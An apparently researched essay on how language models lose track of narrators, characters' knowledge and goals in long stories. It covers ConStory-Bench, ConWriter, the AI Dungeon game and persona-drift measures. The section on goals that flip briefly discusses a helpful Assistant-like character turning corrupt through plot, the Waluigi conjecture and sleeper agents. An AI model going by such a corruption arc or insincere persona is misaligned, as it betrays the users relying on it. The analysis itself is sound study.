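Nearly every sentence of narration repeats its person and tense, so a model has plenty of evidence for both. Slips in person or tense should be most likely after the narration has stopped for a while. In dialogue, most verbs are in the present tense and "I" means whoever is speaking. After two pages of dialogue, the last narrated sentence may be a thousand tokens back. A letter, a dream or a chapter heading also interrupts the narration. This account is an inference from how prediction works, and it doesn't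 require a long context. If a first-person story slips into the third person for two sentences, those sentences make the model more likely to continue in the third person.

A story's viewpoint can change without a grammatical error. Suppose a lodger is narrating: "I waved from the gate. Mrs Pell waved back, and thought of the son she had not written to since spring." The lodger can't see her thoughts, but a third-person novelist could have written the second sentence, since it contains no "I". The story could still explain the slip, because the lodger may be writing years later, after she told him. The memory half of the test settles whether the narrator has changed. If he wonders on the next page whether she has any children, the story has lost the narrator who knew about the son.

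### Characters who know too much

On page 5 the lodger goes alone to a pawnbroker and sells Mrs Pell's clock. On page 9 Mrs Pell says, "You'll have had four pounds for that clock."

The model's single context includes the sale but doesn't label which characters were in the shop. To keep Mrs Pell ignorant, the model has to work out from the scenes who saw and heard what. But things mentioned recently in a text tend to come up again, and this much simpler pattern makes her more likely to mention the sale. Once she does, the line stays in the context, so the mistake is hard to undo. If each of her lines has a 1 per cent chance of giving the secret away, she will reveal it within fifty of her lines in about 40 per cent of rollouts.

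Other excess knowledge comes from the model's training rather than the story's text. Mrs Pell has no medical background, yet she may name the exact bone the lodger has broken. Kang and colleagues call the missing ignorance "nescience" and consider it among the hardest human characteristics to simulate. They say base and instruction-tuned models both struggle to "unknow" what a persona would not know. A model asked to be a schoolchild has trouble getting stuck where a schoolchild would, or trying a realistic wrong method. Base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than humans make them.

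Base models can give characters knowledge that people of their background would probably lack. An exact predictor of a mixture of speakers would make a landlady's mistakes as often as landladies do. Part of the explanation may be that people who write about fractures mostly know something about them, so the subject itself makes informed speakers more likely. The rest would be model error. Kang and colleagues list the problem as an open challenge and give no measurements of it. They are exploring a remedy in which a second, instruction-tuned model estimates the probability that a person of the character's background would know a given fact. The method accepts the base model's line with that probability, and otherwise asks for another line with an instruction to leave the fact out.

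TimeChara, a 2024 benchmark, tested a related kind of leak. A model plays a character from a well-known novel at a given point in the plot, and the test checks whether the character mentions later events. This gives a way to measure such leaks, but it applies only loosely to rollouts. The training data includes the later chapters of a famous novel, but the later chapters of Mrs Pell's story don't exist yet, so anything she shouldn't know has to come from the pages already written or from general knowledge.

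### Goals that fade and goals that flip

Suppose the lodger took the room to search the attic for his father's letters. By page 12 he is papering the hall, and the attic never comes up again. A dropped goal like this is much harder to point to than a change of tense, because no single sentence is wrong.

A character can lose a goal simply because the story goes a few pages without mentioning it. Suppose a live goal comes up on 60 per cent of a story's pages and an abandoned one on 10 per cent. Three pages without a mention multiply the odds that the goal is live by $(0.4/0.9)^3$, or 0.088. If the odds began at nine to one, the goal is now slightly more likely to be abandoned than live, and the chance that the next page mentions it has fallen from 55 to 32 per cent. About 13 per cent of rollouts would begin with such a gap. An exact predictor would still abandon goals only as often as human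 authors do. A model that makes poor use of a story's early pages would abandon goals more often, which would fit the fading intentions that Kang and colleagues report.

A reversed goal is easier to see: "There was nothing up there worth keeping, I told her, and I helped her burn the lot." Perhaps the lodger has changed his mind. Perhaps he was never sincere, as the Waluigi conjecture would have it. Marks and colleagues describe a further possibility under the heading "authors and narratives", in which the turn belongs to the plot. Their concern is the Assistant, and their example is a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which a genuinely helpful character later becomes corrupt. Such a character has no plan to turn bad and hides nothing. The implied author has the plan, or no one does and the story is simply of a kind that goes that way. In the latter case, they note, there is no human-like mind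 left to analyse, although the story is still anchored in the kinds of text the model trained on. (They also mention *The Manchurian Candidate*, whose sleeper agent doesn't know what he is.)

They offer this as one picture among several and don't test it. A test would have to vary the author's intentions while holding the character's mind fixed. One could take ten pages in which Mrs Pell is kind, put "A Comedy" under the title in one version and "A Tragedy" in the other, and have a base model continue each version several hundred times. Mrs Pell doesn't know which label the story has, so if she turns cruel much more often in the tragedy, something outside her is having an effect.

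That wouldn't be enough, because the word "tragedy" may also have changed the model's estimate of her underlying character. So a separate set of runs would stop at page 10 and continue with her private diary. If Mrs Pell's diary is already malicious in the tragedy, the ordinary explanation is correct and she was a different woman from the start. If the two diaries are equally kind and the later cruelty still differs, the plot explanation becomes much more plausible. If her turns to cruelty cluster before the last chapter, whatever has happened to her by then, that would also suggest they come from an author's plotting.

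A character who turns bad because of the plot can easily pass the test for legitimate change, because a good corruption story has causes throughout and the character remembers being better. This is fine as fiction, but it becomes a problem when someone was relying on the character to stay good.

### ConStory-Bench

Dialogue researchers usually score a speaker's lines against a persona description, but a story has to be checked against itself. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, ConStory-Bench, with 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of the prompts, 751 give a minimal set-up (generation), 432 describe an opening to continue (continuation), 422 supply an outline to fill out (expansion), and 395 fix the beginning and the end (completion).

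The benchmark sorts errors into 19 subtypes under five headings: timeline and plot logic, characterisation, world-building and setting, factual detail, and narrative and style. A change of person or viewpoint is a "perspective confusion", under narrative and style. A character who knows something they shouldn't is a "knowledge contradiction", under characterisation. A goal that disappears is an "abandoned plot element", under timeline and plot logic.

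OpenAI's o4-mini checks for contradictions by extracting suspicious passages for each heading and comparing them in pairs. For each contradiction, it records the two quotations and its reason. This works well for a change of eye colour but badly for a dropped goal, which leaves only one passage, with nothing to compare it to.

The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over stories. The table shows eight of the systems.

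| Model | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words | Characterisation only | Narrative and style only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.537 | 0.009 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
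| Kimi K2 (2509) | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.300 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Suri-i-ORPO | 4,279 | 0.60 | 2.445 | 0.129 | 0.236 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 | 0.133 | 0.004 |

Most errors concern facts and timelines, such as a wrong name or an impossible date, and only a small share involve characters and narrators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made one narrative or style error in about 2.5 million words. If that rate were right, narrator slippage would be almost nonexistent in models of this kind.

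The checker misses many errors, however. When Li, Guo and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories to validate it, it found 55 per cent of them overall, but only 35 per cent of those under narrative and style. Two professional web novelists found far fewer, either 14 or 17 per cent, as the paper gives both figures. They were paid a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so their result is a poor guide to what a careful reader would catch.

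False alarms may be the bigger problem. In the validation set, 72 of the checker's 622 flags were wrong, or 0.36 false alarms per story. Most models in the table have fewer total errors per story than that. The rate must be lower on ordinary stories, or GPT-5 could not score 0.09 errors per story, and some of the 72 may be real mistakes that nobody planted. Still, many of the errors the benchmark counts could be false alarms. If false alarms occur at a fairly constant rate per story, that would also help explain why models that write very short stories tend to have the highest error densities.

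The paper prints five detections as examples, and on the quoted lines three of them look like sound storytelling:

- In the narrator example, one sentence begins "I stood frozen" and another in the same paragraph reports that a cabin trembled under Froshi's grief. The checker calls this a shift between third and first person, but a first-person narrator can say both.
- A hitchhiker who started "a full decade before the millennium turned" later says he has been at it for about six years. That works if the story takes place around 1996.
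- An opera house is a ruin where the narrator now plays, and full of life on a night he remembers.

Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell deliberate contradictions, such as a surprise ending, from mistakes. These examples suggest that it also has trouble with memory and first-person narration, and the lodger's story relies on both.

### Where in a story the errors fall

The number of flagged errors rose roughly in proportion to story length, so a story twice as long had about twice as many. The correlation was very strong for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.97) and much weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48). There was no sign of a length beyond which stories collapsed entirely.

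For each error, the researchers recorded where the original fact and the contradiction appeared. For memory contradictions, in which a character forgets or misremembers something, the fact appeared on average 22 per cent of the way through the story and the contradiction at 38 per cent. In a 9,000-word story, the average gap between them is about 2,300 words. For perspective confusions the gap is only about 400 words, and they occur early, around 12 per cent of the way in. This fits the idea that errors in a narrator's perspective contradict nearby text, while errors in a character's memory contradict text much further back, but perspective confusions are so rare that their averages rest on few cases.

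The paper reports that most contradictions fall in the middle of the story, between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through, but its averages are mostly a little earlier, at 34 to 41 per cent, with contradictory dates at 49. If any two sentences in a story were equally likely to clash, the later one would be two-thirds of the way through on average, well after the flagged contradictions. Either the models contradict themselves less as the story goes on, which seems unlikely, or o4-mini checks the later parts of a long story less thoroughly. Less thorough checking would hide the decline that people who run long rollouts worry about.

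Li, Guo and colleagues found that in two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, the entropy of next-token predictions was 12 and 19 per cent higher in passages containing errors than in the stories as a whole. They propose using higher entropy as an early warning. But sentences that can contradict something state names, numbers and places, where many continuations are possible whether or not the writer gets them right. A fair comparison would use correct sentences of the same kind, and they compared only with the whole text.

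The benchmark includes no base models, and its prompts don't suit them. Even the continuation task, in the paper's printed example, is an instruction describing an opening rather than a page to extend. The low error rates probably don't carry over to base models. Post-trained models have lower entropy on their own text, so they take fewer of the unlikely turns that change a character, and reasoning models can plan a story before writing it. The evidence on reasoning is mixed, though: Qwen3-235B made 0.56 errors per 10,000 words with thinking and 1.45 without, but DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3. The contrast between local slips and distant contradictions is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how far back the relevant text is rather than on the voice a model was trained to use.

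### Keeping the facts outside the story

If characters fail because the model has to reconstruct their state from the text each time, software could keep a record of that state. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system that writes one scene at a time and trains no model. A fixed memory holds the premise, the rules of the world, the characters' attributes and the style. A changing memory holds events, relationships, the timeline and unresolved threads. Before each scene, the system lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. Afterwards it checks the draft against the list, rewrites the sentences that violate it, and updates the memory only if the scene passes. For the lodger, "has not found the letters" would stay in the unresolved threads however many pages he spent papering the hall.

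They tested ConWriter on the first five prompts from each ConStory-Bench task, twenty stories in all, at minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. They used Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano, which they call "base LLMs", meaning the model inside the system, but all three are post-trained. They compared ConWriter with direct generation and with DOME, an earlier method that uses outlines and a memory. The scores are errors per 10,000 words, averaged over the three models.

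| Minimum length | Direct generation | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

For Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the paper reports a 79 per cent reduction in error density, from 0.166 to 0.035. Each figure corresponds to one flagged error in twenty stories, and ConWriter's density is lower because its error occurred in a story of about 14,000 words. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words, the improvement is real, from eight or more errors to one.

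The changing record of the story's state appears to be the most useful part of the system. Removing it, again with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words, raised the density from 0.13 to 0.75, compared with 0.68 without the checks on each scene and 0.55 without the monitor that flags uncertain sentences. The system's advantage over direct generation shrinks as stories get longer.

On five of the continuation prompts, GPT-5.4-nano used about 509,000 tokens per story with ConWriter and 39,000 without it. Repeated correction also worked poorly with GPT-5, which sometimes failed to fix the errors the checker reported, or fixed them but missed the required length. The paper therefore reports results for GPT-5 with ConWriter only at 3,000 words. The study does not show whether a base model would respond to the corrections.

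### Does the model register the contradiction?

A story can go wrong because the model fails to detect an inconsistency or because it detects one and continues anyway. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tests detection using pairs of stories that are identical except that one contains an incoherent sentence. It trains linear probes, which are simple yes-or-no classifiers, on a model's internal activations to tell the two versions apart. Both versions of a story always went into the same data split, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the plot.

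At the last token of the critical sentence, the probes were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At the last token of the whole story, their accuracy was generally much lower, especially in smaller models. The paper suggests the distinction may decay as the model processes later text.

A signal that is missing at the last token may still be available further back. The activations at the last token mostly serve to predict what comes next, and a transformer can still attend to the earlier sentence. Probes can't show whether the model uses that signal, because they only measure what can be read from the activations.

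The paper's models include instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. A similar signal probably exists in their base versions, since internal features tend to keep their meaning through post-training, but it could affect the text that follows quite differently. For a model that predicts documents, a vegetarian character eating a cheeseburger is evidence about the author, who may be careless, joking, or setting up a secret. Careless authors contradict themselves again, so a base model may detect the contradiction and respond by writing more of them.

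## What did AI Dungeon show about unscripted characters?

Players of the text game AI Dungeon were posting contradictions like these in 2019, years before ConStory-Bench began to count them. In the game, a person types what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. Nobody scripts the other characters, so an innkeeper doesn't exist until the model mentions him, and the text is the only record of him.

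The best-documented version of AI Dungeon ran on GPT-2 fine-tuned on adventure stories, so it wasn't a pure base model. But the fine-tuning was still next-token prediction on documents, and it wasn't meant to turn the model into an assistant.

### From a menu to a text box

Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, had the idea for AI Dungeon at a hackathon in March 2019. In an interview with Harris (2020), *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, he dated the first release to May, while 50 Years of Text Games' *2019* gives 15 April. That version ran on the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and AI Weirdness' *Dungeon crawling or lucid dreaming* (2019) describes the model as fine-tuned. The model wrote both the story and a menu of actions to choose from. According to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with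 GPT-2* (2019), the software gave the model the opening, the last block of story and the last action on each turn. A character from two blocks back was therefore missing from the model's input unless one of these mentioned them.

Even the narrator was unstable. *50 Years of Text Games* prints a sample game in which the player enters a dungeon to avenge a murdered family. One choice later, a character called Meg has appeared, and the next menu includes an option to attack "me" with a slice of bread. Another option reads partly like a forum post recommending a story.

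Walton released the second version on 5 December 2019, announcing it on the AI Dungeon blog (2019). It replaced the menu with a text box and used the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI had published the month before. mxdwn's *AI Dungeon 2 is an “Infinite” Text-Based Adventure Game* reports that Walton had fine-tuned the model on stories from chooseyourstory.com, a site for interactive gamebooks. *Here Be Dragons* puts the amount at 30 megabytes. That is less than a thousandth of the 40 gigabytes of text GPT-2 was originally trained on.

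*AIDungeon2*, AI Dungeon's guide for programmers, describes the form of that text. Walton stored each gamebook as a tree, in which every action leads to a result and then to further actions, and wrote the trees out as one long file. A story in the file opens with "You are" and a short description. The reader's actions, on lines that begin with ">", then alternate with passages that give the results, so the most likely text after any result is the player's next move. The model learned to write the player's part along with everyone else's, just as a model trained on chat logs learns to write the user's questions.

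The game moved to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in the summer of 2020. 50 Years of Text Games dates the move to June, while other accounts give July. Paying subscribers got a version named Dragon. In the printed sample, a voice behind a library door asks why the player wants a certain book, says that he guards the library, and will let the player try for the book only if the player beats him at chess. Over several turns he stays at his post, remains suspicious and holds to his condition. This is a single excerpt, chosen to show how far the game had come, and in it the player's character still speaks a line that, as printed, no player typed.

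### How a turn works

If the player types "search for another book", the software rewrites this as "> You search for another book.", adds it to the recent story and sends the whole text to the model. It then prints the model's continuation and waits for the player. Walton told Harris that the software also cut unfinished sentences and end-of-text tokens from the output. The model therefore couldn't end a story by predicting that the document was over.

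In 2019, AI Dungeon sent the model the story's opening and the last few exchanges on each turn. *50 Years of Text Games* gives the number of exchanges as eight, and *Here Be Dragons* as ten. The model therefore always received "You are JJ, a peasant", but it received information about characters JJ met later only while recent exchanges mentioned them.

*How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (Hua and Raley, 2023) distinguishes a model's own code from the code of the application around it, and uses AI Dungeon as one of its two case studies. The application rewrites the player's words into the second person to match the form of the gamebooks, so that the model receives a familiar kind of document. This still works much the same way. According to AI Dungeon's *New Player Guide*, the "Do" box usually adds "You" and changes "I" to "You", and the "Say" box wraps the words in "You say". A third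 box, "Story", leaves the grammar alone, and Latitude, the company that Walton founded to run the game, warns that first-person text typed there may pull the rest of the story into the first person.

The rewriting also makes the player's sentences look much like the model's. Both begin with "You", and only the ">" marks the player's sentences.

### Where the characters went

Within days of the December announcement, players pasted transcripts under it. In one, the player's character, a peasant named JJ, has a sister "who is also named JJ". The player tells her that she isn't real, and she runs off crying. The model then has JJ say that he loves her, which the player didn't type. A few turns later she asks him to come back to her house, and the model adds "You agree", which the player didn't type either.

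Taking over the player's character in this way matched the training data. Gamebooks routinely narrate what "you" do between choices, and a model trained on them will do the same. The sister's change is harder to explain. She and JJ work in the same fields at the start, and by the end she has her own house and seems to be his sweetheart, although this is never stated. In fiction, tears, embraces and "I love you" probably come up more often between lovers than between siblings, so each would make a romance a little more likely.

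The player also did a lot to unsettle her. When he tells her that she is in a video game, she answers "Yes I am" and says she is happy anyway. The model could not treat his remark as a joke from outside the story, because it was a line in the document that she had to respond to.

In another game, a spy in Chicago asks a policeman whether he is a robot. The reply begins, "Yes I am". Two lines without a named speaker follow, and in the second, someone wants to see a policeman. The policeman then says that he isn't a robot. The request to see a policeman must be the spy's, though the player hadn't written it. On the next turn, the policeman arranges to meet the spy at the station at midnight, and in the next sentence he is "very surprised" when the spy arrives.

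Settings changed too. One commenter found a car and a truck in a fantasy world. In the oddest case, the player is the AI Dungeon software itself and decides to buy processing power from Amazon Web Services. The model responds with an encyclopedia entry on Amazon Web Services that includes a customer count. The next few replies read like a guide to computer security, where "you" means the recipient of a fraudulent email rather than the hero planning to send one. When the story resumes, the roles have reversed, and Jeff Bezos is phishing the player.

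Unlike many rollouts that leave a story, that game returned to it. The player kept typing actions, and each one made the text more likely to continue as an adventure, whereas an unattended base model gets no such input.

In these three games, the relevant lines were still in the model's input, which held eight to ten exchanges. The sister's invitation came on the sixth action, the encyclopedia entry on the third, and the policeman contradicted himself within a single reply. A longer context window would therefore not have prevented any of these failures, though a better model might have.

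Some characters got stuck in loops. One player typed "find love" and got "You find a woman" twelve times. The player then typed "stop repeating myself" and got "You stop repeating yourself", also twelve times. The software tried to catch such loops and asked for a different action, but it missed many. Walton told Harris that repetition was a big problem with GPT-2, especially at low temperatures. In *AI Dungeon 2 model*, lukasstraub2 recommends running the 2019 model at a temperature of 0.4, with a top-p of 0.9 and a limit to the forty most likely tokens. If the game ran near those settings, loops were likely.

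### Putting the character back into the text

*50 Years of Text Games* notes that an ordinary game's program keeps track of characters and their belongings, while AI Dungeon had only text. Most of Latitude's remedies therefore added more text to the model's input. The table follows the order given in Latitude's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?*

| Feature | Text the software inserts | Position |
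|---|---|---|
| AI Instructions | Rules for the narrator | At the start, as a system prompt |
| Plot Essentials (formerly Memory) | Facts that should always hold | Before the story |
| Story Cards | A person, place or thing, when one of its keywords has come up recently | After Plot Essentials, under the heading "World Lore" |
| Story Summary | The plot so far, in brief | After the cards |
| Memory Bank | Condensed earlier passages that bear on the latest action | After the summary, before the recent story |
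| Author's Note | Genre, tone or style, in square brackets | After the recent story, just before the latest action |

The oldest of these remedies is the Memory field. In one published game from 2020, two players tried to be the last surviving unicorn, but the model kept treating "you" as a human even after they edited the text to say otherwise. In a later game, they stored the fact that the player was a unicorn in Memory, which added it to the input on every turn, and the model treated the player as one. Most "you" characters in its training stories were presumably people, and one mention on an earlier page does little to counter that.

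However, the model doesn't always follow stored facts. AI Dungeon's *What is Memory?* warned players that the model wouldn't always refer to the stored text or even repeat it correctly, and advised them to keep it under 1,000 characters, although the field allowed 4,000. A predictor treats the stored text as more evidence about the story, placed in a prominent position.

Story Cards serve the same purpose as the older World Info entries. If the lodger's story were running in the game, a card with the keyword "Pell" could describe her as quiet and without medical training. The software searches at least the last four actions for keywords, and more when it has room. If the lodger calls her "the landlady" for ten turns, her card drops out of the prompt, and the model could write her as a surgeon until someone uses her name. Adding "landlady" as a second keyword would prevent this.

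All these texts reduce the space left for the story. Latitude lets the fixed texts (the instructions, essentials, summary, note and latest action) take up to 70 per cent of the context. Of what remains, roughly half goes to the recent story and a quarter each to the cards and the Memory Bank. If a player has 4,000 tokens, as several of the free models offer, and the fixed texts use 1,000, the recent story gets 1,500. The *New Player Guide* estimates that 16,000 tokens hold over a hundred actions, or at most 160 tokens each, so 1,500 tokens hold about ten. If the player's descriptions are so long that the fixed texts reach the limit of 2,800 tokens, the recent story shrinks to 600, or about four actions. The context would then describe Mrs Pell in detail but include very little of what she has just done.

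In autumn 2020, Latitude added a quest tracker and trained a separate model to recognise sentences that show the player has achieved a goal. The tracker kept a record of the goal outside the story, but it couldn't stop the storytelling model from dropping the quest.

### Undo and retry

The December 2019 game had a "revert" command, which took back the last action. Later versions let players edit the text or have the model write its last reply again. These tools may be the most effective of all, because they remove a bad line before the model can build on it. In the 2020 unicorn story, the players changed one pronoun to make an inventor a woman, and the model went on to call her "she" without further help.

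Retries also make the game's records unreliable, because a saved story contains only the replies the player kept. 50 Years of Text Games prints a rare exception from the GPT-2 version, with the retry marked. After a wizard opens a strange book, the model writes that he feels weak and tired. The player asks for another reply, and the model writes that he feels stronger than ever and realises he has magical powers. Someone who read only the saved story would see the wizard grow steadily stronger and would not know that the model had first described him as weak.

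Players could delete replies they didn't like, so a polished adventure overstates how consistent the model kept its characters. The comments under the announcement have the opposite bias, because people post mistakes they find funny, such as a policeman who contradicts himself. Neither source gives a failure rate. Estimating one would require logs that include the deleted replies, from players who hadn't chosen which games to share.

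### The game in 2026

By June 2026 players could choose among many models, and AI Dungeon's *AI Models and their Differences* lists what most of them were built from. Two of the smaller ones, Muse and Wayfarer Small 2, started as the base version of Mistral NeMo and were trained further on stories, roughly as in 2019. Developers then used preference training on Muse. Other models start from ones already trained to follow instructions. AI Dungeon's *Equinox-31B*, for example, adds story training to the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4. The list also calls plain Gemma 31B a "base" model, but this is the same instruction-tuned version without the story training.

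AI Dungeon's Dynamic option switches randomly between models during a game to reduce repetition. One model may introduce a character and another write her next line, and she carries over only because both models continue the same text.

The game's help pages still answer questions about the 2019 faults. Players who want to stop Muse from talking for their character are advised to forbid it in the Author's Note. The same page recommends the Author's Note for getting Muse to write in the third person, because asking for it in the instructions at the start may not work consistently. This fits the idea that text near the end has more influence, though the developer gives no counts to support the advice. Nova, a larger model, may describe the player character's feelings unasked, and the page advises players to check that the story contains no earlier instance, because the model will imitate it.

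Training has replaced some faults with others. Wayfarer Small 2, which was trained on second-person adventures, has a reputation for leaving decisions to the player, and it is hard to make it act for them. But it has trouble staying in the third person, and even the word "protagonist" in a description can make it switch back to "you".

Latitude also runs a separate game, Voyage, which it opened to everyone in August 2026. Voyage's software stores inventory, health and relationships as data alongside the generated narration, so the model doesn't have to work them out from the story each time.

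## How is drift in a simulated speaker measured, and how large is it?

Researchers can't get a failure rate from saved AI Dungeon games, so they generate conversations themselves, keep every line, and apply the same test early and late. They may repeat a question, rate the character's behaviour, check whether a line still sounds like the right person, or compare descriptions the character writes of itself at different points. ConStory-Bench instead counts contradictions per 10,000 words of story, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks drift in a model's internal activations, so neither follows one speaker's words. Nearly all the results come from post-trained models.

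### Asking the same question again

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of one chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own standing instruction, such as to reply in French or to sound very happy. After the conversation ended, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the first copy's message with a fixed test question, and had the second copy answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the question was what a tourist should do in London, and the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The test question never enters the real conversation, so asking it in round 3 can't affect round 4.

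One study used 100 instructions, each with its own question and scoring program, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations between speakers given random pairs of instructions. LLaMA-2-chat-70B, a post-trained model from Meta, followed its instruction less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's lines.

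The decline was gradual, and the eight rounds that later papers cite were the length of the experiment, not a threshold. Results since then vary a great deal by model. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024) assigned personas to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that had drifted a lot without one. GPT-4o had kept five identity factors steady without a persona, but with one it kept two steady in one group of personas and six in another, so assigning a persona did not reliably prevent drift.

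*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions, where the simulated character is the Assistant. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. The software sometimes replaces the conversation with a summary to save space. Across 169 of these replacements, the persona score changed by 0.03 on average, less than the 0.08 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Shortening the text therefore doesn't by itself restore the original character, perhaps because the summary carries over the changed manner.

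A language detector works for French, but nobody can write a short program that recognises a woman who hides her past. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, kept the repeated question and replaced the program with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Before the conversation, the model answers questions about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivations. After turn $t$ the researchers ask the same questions again and compute

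$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\!\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

where $A^{(0)}$ is the answer from before the conversation, $A^{(t)}$ is the later answer and $E$ is the embedding. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so an unchanged answer has a drift of zero.

Suppose someone asks Mrs Pell what worries her most, once before the conversation and again after 4, 8 and 12 turns. The table gives a two-number embedding of each answer, which is enough to show the arithmetic, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each pair has length one and the starting pair is (1, 0), so a pair's cosine with the starting pair is its first number.

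| Turn | Embedding of her answer | Cosine with first answer | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 8 | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 12 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Luo and Laban summarise such a series by the area under its curve. If straight lines join the points, the three four-turn stretches have areas of 4 × 0.02, 4 × 0.12 and 4 × 0.30, which add up to 1.76. Dividing by 12 turns gives an average drift of about 0.15.

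The area does not show the order of events. If her three later answers had drifts of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.04, the total would also be 1.76. In that conversation she would drift early and then recover, while in the original one her drift is still increasing at the end. The curve is needed to tell the two conversations apart.

Luo and Laban used the measure to compare two ways of showing a model the conversation so far. They tested 50 personas, with three conversations each and at most 20 utterances per conversation. In the usual way, the model reads a transcript with fixed role labels. In theirs, the software records who said each line and labels it separately for each model as its own or its partner's. For GPT-4o-mini, the relabelling lowered drift by 0.024 on concerns, 0.031 on motivations and 0.042 on emotions. The drop on emotions is small in absolute terms, but it is three-quarters of a standard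 deviation, which is a fairly large effect. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference on motivations was 0.006, which could easily be due to chance.

Lower drift isn't always better, though. The persona in these conversations is a client who brings a problem to an adviser, and a client whose worry has eased should answer the question about emotions differently. The formula counts that change as drift, so a lower score could mean either that the persona is more consistent or that the advice has no effect on it.

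The distance also depends on the embedding. "I was a surgeon" and "I was never a surgeon" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close even though they contradict each other. Sampling also affects the distance, because a model at temperature 1 gives somewhat different answers to the same question even when nothing has happened in between. Luo and Laban avoided this by having the model always choose the most likely token. For an ordinary rollout, one would ask the opening question several times and subtract the typical distance between those answers.

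### Rating what the character does

A character can keep describing itself correctly while acting less like its assigned persona. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play people with assigned traits and compared their self-reports with observers' ratings of their conversation. The self-reports hardly changed from early to late turns, while the observers saw less and less of the assigned persona.

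Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, used observer ratings on a larger scale, in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. A model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, and four language models rated each block of four turns on 18 items from a clinical questionnaire. Each item is scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 54. The raters saw neither the persona description nor the rest of the conversation. The ratings drifted even when the software repeated the persona partway through.

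These four models also rated the performances, so each one helped score its own. Averaging the four ratings reduces any bias toward a model's own work but doesn't remove errors that all four share.

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) suggests that the falling ratings in its results may also reflect fewer opportunities to show the persona, since raters can score only what a segment contains. A student has many chances to seem distracted while describing a group project, but few while agreeing on when to meet tomorrow. The paper adds that people rate their own restlessness higher than observers do, so a gap between the two scores is normal and only its widening needs explaining.

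One could give a character the same opportunity to show a trait by staging the same small scene at several points in the rollout. If the lodger is late with the rent on page 2 and again on page 12, a rater can compare how Mrs Pell deals with it each time. This would catch a change that repeated questions about her character could miss, such as if she still calls herself blunt but now lets everyone off.

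### Guessing who is speaking

Both kinds of test so far depend on someone's idea of what the persona should be like. Speaker attribution instead compares simulated lines with what real people said. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) used recordings of three public bodies: the District of Columbia Court of Appeals (10 transcripts), the school board of Albemarle County in Virginia (32) and the Waipā District Council in New Zealand (80). They had models play the judges, board members and councillors in new simulated meetings.

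They trained a classifier on the real speech to name the person most likely to have said a given utterance. Speaker attribution accuracy is the share of simulated utterances that the classifier assigns to the intended speaker. To measure drift, they computed it separately for the first and final tenths of each meeting. The change is

$$\Delta\text{SAA} = \text{SAA}_{\text{final 10\%}} - \text{SAA}_{\text{first 10\%}}$$

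so a negative value means that the speakers became harder to recognise. (The caption of one figure gives the subtraction the other way round, but the paper's text treats negative values as deterioration throughout.)

The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran in two versions, one with only a detailed prompt about the person it was playing and one that Merrill and Srivastava had also fine-tuned on the transcripts. Both versions ran with and without tags, short labels that mark what a turn does, such as proposing a motion. The largest changes came from the court:

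| Model, on the Court of Appeals | Prompt only, with tags | Prompt only, no tags | Fine-tuned, with tags | Fine-tuned, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.448 | −0.383 | +0.127 | −0.034 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.302 | −0.353 | +0.160 | +0.109 |

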